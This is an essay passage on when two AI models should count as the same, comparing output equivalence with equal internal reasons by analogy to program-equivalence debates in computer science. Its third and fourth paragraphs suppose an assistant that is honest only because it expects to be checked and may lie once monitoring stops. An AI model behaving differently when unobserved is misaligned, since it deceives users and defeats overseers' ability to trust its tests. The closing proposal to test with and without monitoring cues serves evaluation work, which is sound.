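Even people who agree on the weights may disagree about what to compare. Suppose two assistants give the same honest answers in every test, one because users need the truth and the other because it expects someone to check its answers. People might disagree about whether the two have the same values. Computer scientists face a similar question about when two programs are the same. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extreme views, that no two programs are really the same and that all programs that perform the same operation are.

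One argument for comparing only responses is that an internal difference that never changes any response can't help or harm a user. A commenter on *Distance Functions are Hard* also observes that people successfully delegate tasks to one another even though different brains appear to learn different representations. Networks with nearly equal outputs can have quite different representations too, so strictly requiring internals to match would rule out models that nobody has a practical reason to distinguish.

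Requiring equal reasons also brings back the problem that the 2018 group could not solve, because somebody has to define when two reasons are the same. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers used repeated subtraction and the modern version uses division, but Blass and colleagues note that most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) offers only a family of equivalence relations that each capture sameness to some degree, so somebody still has to choose the degree.

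On the other side, Doubrovinski calls it far too coarse to treat programs as equivalent whenever they give the same outputs. A fast method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of towns gives the same answer as a method that tries every possible network, but with many towns the second would never finish in practice. An assistant's reasons matter because they help predict its responses outside the tests. The assistant that expects to be checked may lie once the checks stop. Further training can also separate two models, as it did with model A and the copy of A with an extra layer.

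A defender of equal responses can answer that all these differences do show up in responses, provided the tests cover unmonitored conversations and behaviour after further training. This answer removes most of the disagreement, but not for two models that would respond alike under every possible condition. Some people would still deny that the second assistant is honest, just as they would deny it of an accountant who keeps accurate books only for fear of an audit. No experiment could settle that dispute, because the two models are assumed never to respond differently.

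The wider set of responses is the more useful standard for someone replacing a model, because a tester can at least sample from it. The tester can run the same scenarios with and without signs of monitoring, then run them again after giving both models the same further training.
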